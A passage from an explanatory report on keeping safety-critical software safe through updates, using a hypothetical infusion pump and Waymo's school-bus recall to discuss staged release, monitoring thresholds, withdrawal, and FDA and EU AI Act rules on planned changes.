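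The result therefore depends heavily on the 90% figure, and a count of difficult scenarios is weak evidence for that figure because summer could have fewer difficult scenarios overall but more of the kind this car handles worst.

The software in the example also stays unchanged, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues plan to extend the method to updates. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, by Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, describes a related method for when a system is replaced with one that its makers think is better. Engineers have long used the records of older mechanical equipment to assess its replacements, but the claim that the replacement is no worse is harder to defend for software, where a small edit can affect distant parts of the program. The pump's makers could defend that claim more easily for a corrected line in a short, separate function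 than for a retrained network.

### Releasing in stages

Some doubt about a change will remain until people use the new version. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem in which developers need large-scale use to become confident that a car is safe, but need that confidence to justify large-scale use. A common solution is to start with a small fleet, which limits the harm while doubt is greatest, and to use its safe operation as evidence for a larger one. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose managing the release so that the risk stays acceptable at every step.

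Suppose an update to the pump has a fault that causes one overdose per 10,000 hours, and the makers need a week to recognise the first overdose and stop the pumps.

| Pumps with the update | Average time to the first overdose | Average further overdoses before the pumps stop |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 weeks | 0.17 |
| 100 | 4 days | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 10 hours | 17 |

The delay matters as much as the size of the fleet. If the makers could stop the pumps within a day, even a thousand pumps would cause only about 2.4 further overdoses on average. A small fleet also takes longer to provide evidence. Ten pumps need about four months to run the 30,000 overdose-free hours that would rule out such a fault with 95% classical confidence.

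The guarantee is also weaker when the next stage has more hours. With a 90% starting probability that the software is fault-free, the method that Rushby and colleagues applied to aircraft fleets gave at least a 97.4% chance that a second stage with as many hours as the first would be free of failures. If the second stage has three times as many hours as the first, that minimum falls to 95.1%.

In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) shows how much early experience can matter. Suppose developers are 90% sure that the chance of an accident per mission is 1 in 10 million, but think it could otherwise be 1 in 100. The average chance is then about 1 in 1,000, but 1,000 missions without an accident would lower it to about 1.5 in 10 million.

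Staged release works only if early users encounter a fault before later users do. Suppose the update mishandles the change to summer time. The pumps pass every stage during the winter, and then all thousand fail on the same night. An attacker who found one weakness in the software could also make them all fail at once. Stopping the pumps the next morning would not help patients who had already received an overdose.

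To guard against this, the makers could set the clocks forward on some test pumps and keep part of the fleet on the old version. But *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that different versions in one fleet must also interact safely. Where even one failure would be intolerable, the makers still need strong evidence before release, however small the first stage is.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

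Makers who wait for overdoses may learn about a bad update far too late. In the three-layer design, the controller commands a dangerous speed once per 100,000 hours, and the limiter and alarm catch all but 1 in 1,000 of those commands. If an update made the dangerous commands five times as frequent, the first overdose would still take an average of 2.3 years to appear, even with a thousand pumps.

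The limiter's trips would show the change much sooner, because their average would rise from 1.7 a week to 8.4. A rule to halt the release after six trips in one week would have an 84% chance of halting it in the first week. If the pump had not changed, the same rule would cause a false alarm about once every two and a half years. The makers should choose the threshold before the release, because afterwards they will be tempted to explain each trip away. The pumps' logs also need to record which software version was running, as in the logs Salako and Muhammad describe, or the makers will mix up the old version's hours with the new one's.

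Waymo's monitoring found the first known school-bus incident on 22 September 2025 without a police citation. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such incidents, and on 30 October the company decided to install a fix outside its normal schedule. The faulty version had been in wide use since mid-September, and the last cars received the fix on 17 November. NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, so the cars covered roughly 18 million miles in those nine weeks, though some of those miles were driven with the fix already installed. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault, so crash statistics alone would not have revealed it.

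Withdrawal can be partial. According to NHTSA, when Waymo found that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, it tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that after the school-bus incidents, the Austin district asked the company to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that the cars would obey the law. The pump's makers could keep the old fixed-rate controller ready as a fallback, as long as nurses still knew how to set it.

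Monitoring misses harm that does not show up in what the makers measure. An air bubble that makes a shared flow sensor misread would not trip the limiter. Doses that are slightly too high might slow the recovery of thousands of patients without causing any event that anyone would report. Citations are also an incomplete measure, since Waymo's first known incident did not lead to one.

Monitoring can also show that an assumption in the safety case was wrong, such as the assumption that the wards are like those in the tests. Loba and colleagues therefore want developers to keep checking and updating the safety argument after release.

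### Rules for changes after approval

Requiring new approval for every change would delay urgent fixes, but approving only the first version could leave a very different product in use a few years later. The US Food and Drug Administration and the EU's AI Act address this by letting developers plan changes in advance.

A *predetermined change control plan* describes the changes a medical device maker intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and install them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over such plans in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance on them for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

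The pump's makers could, for example, propose to retrain the network every three months on new records from adult wards. They would install the retrained version only if it did at least as well as the current one on cases they had kept out of the training. They could not use the plan to change the pump's purpose, because the changes have to stay within its intended use.

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, requires a new assessment when a provider makes a *substantial modification* to a high-risk system. This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after it goes on sale, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance do not count as substantial. The Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply to AI in products such as medical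 devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year.

Both sets of rules would let the pump's makers retrain the network as planned, and both rely on the quality of the tests in the plan. If the cases kept out of training include no premature babies, a retrained network could pass its tests every three months while becoming more dangerous for them. The rules also focus on changes to the product. If a hospital let a dose-setting agent read another agent's notes, the first agent's behaviour could change, as happened in Vaid's teams, even though its maker had modified nothing.
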